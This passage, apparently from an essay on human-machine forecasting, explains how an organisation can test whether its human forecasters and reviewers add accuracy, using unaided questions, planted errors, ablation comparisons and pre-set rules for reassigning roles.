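The organisation should have people forecast perhaps one question in ten without any AI, while the machine forecasts them separately. It should choose these questions at random, because staff would otherwise tend to pick easy or familiar ones. Comparing people with the machine on the same questions accounts for some years being harder to predict than others. But the machine may improve over time, so the organisation should also keep an old version of it, or a simple statistical model, as a fixed comparison.

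A small team will detect only a large decline this way. If the gap between a person's Brier score and the comparison model's typically varies by 0.15 from question to question, then with 40 unaided questions a year, the change in the average gap from one year to the next has a margin of error of about 0.07. The team could therefore miss a worsening in people's average score from 0.15 to 0.20. Reading a few forecasters' notes can give an earlier warning, for instance by showing that they no longer look up how often similar events have happened.

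Having forecasters answer some questions without AI may measure their skill but not preserve it. The Polish doctors still did some procedures without AI after it was introduced, so if their decline was real, that practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

**Planted errors.** A coordinator occasionally gives reviewers a machine forecast with a deliberate mistake, such as 80% in place of 20%, a superseded source or the wrong deadline. The coordinator keeps the real forecast and restores it before anyone acts. Staff should know that the organisation does this, but not when. This method avoids the problem of defining a wrong probability, because the coordinator knows exactly what is wrong with the forecast.

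The catch rate is informative only when compared with how often reviewers change forecasts that contain no planted error. Reviewers who change 80% of the planted errors and 70% of the other forecasts aren't detecting much. Estimating the catch rate also requires many tests. If reviewers catch 3 of 10 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 9 of 30 the range is still 15% to 49%. Planting errors more often would narrow the range sooner, but it would make reviewers more alert than they are in ordinary weeks, when errors are rare.

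Xu and colleagues describe tests that remove the language model from a forecasting system to see whether accuracy changes. An organisation can test the effect of human judgement in the same way. It recalculates each published forecast without human estimates or overrides, then measures how far the numbers move and counts how many decisions would have been different. It should also score three sets of forecasts on the same questions: people's first estimates, the machine's original forecasts and the combined forecasts. Where people have a right to dispute forecasts, it should count how many objections led to a change and record how long each took.

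The organisation should write down in advance what it will do with the results. Here is one possible set of rules.

| Result | Change of role |
|---|---|
| The combination clearly beats the machine | Keep people's estimates in the forecast |
| People's first estimates merely repeat the machine's | Hide the machine's forecast until people have entered their own |
| Reviewers catch planted errors, but their overrides lose accuracy | Let them stop a forecast and have it rerun, but not choose the new number |
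| Reviewers miss planted errors | Give them fewer cases and more time, then test again, and stop describing the forecasts as checked if nothing improves |
| The combination is clearly worse than the machine | Move people to choosing questions, finding evidence and making the decision |

"Clearly" should mean that the interval around the difference excludes zero. Most reviews won't produce such a result. When they don't, it is sensible to leave the roles alone and keep collecting data, unless the human work is expensive. People whose answers no longer count towards the forecast should still answer the unaided questions, in case the machine gets worse.

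### Keeping people who add no accuracy

Green's framework supports moving people from making predictions to making decisions. He thinks a trustworthy algorithm may be suitable for a pure prediction problem, but not for a decision that has to balance the prediction against other considerations. Someone who doesn't improve a flood forecast may still be the right person to decide whose fields to flood. Those decisions need checking too, because in experiments Green cites, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other factors.

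Another reason to keep a human team is as insurance against machine failure, and the planted errors show how often the team would catch one. Suppose the team costs 50,000 a year, and each year there is a 5% chance of a machine failure that would lose 2 million if nobody noticed. A team that would catch 60% of such failures saves 60,000 a year on average, which is more than it costs, but one that would catch 30% saves only 30,000 and would have to be justified on other grounds.

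Some organisations will keep people in the forecast because the public wouldn't accept it otherwise, or because staff need the practice. These can be good reasons, but they aren't claims about accuracy, and the organisation shouldn't present them as if they were. It could publish a statement like this invented one:

"Staff estimates make up 25% of our forecasts. Over the last 200 questions, including them worsened our Brier score from 0.140 to 0.142 and added two days to each forecast. We accept this so that we can keep working if the model fails. In our last test, reviewers caught 18 of 30 planted errors. We will review this arrangement in June."
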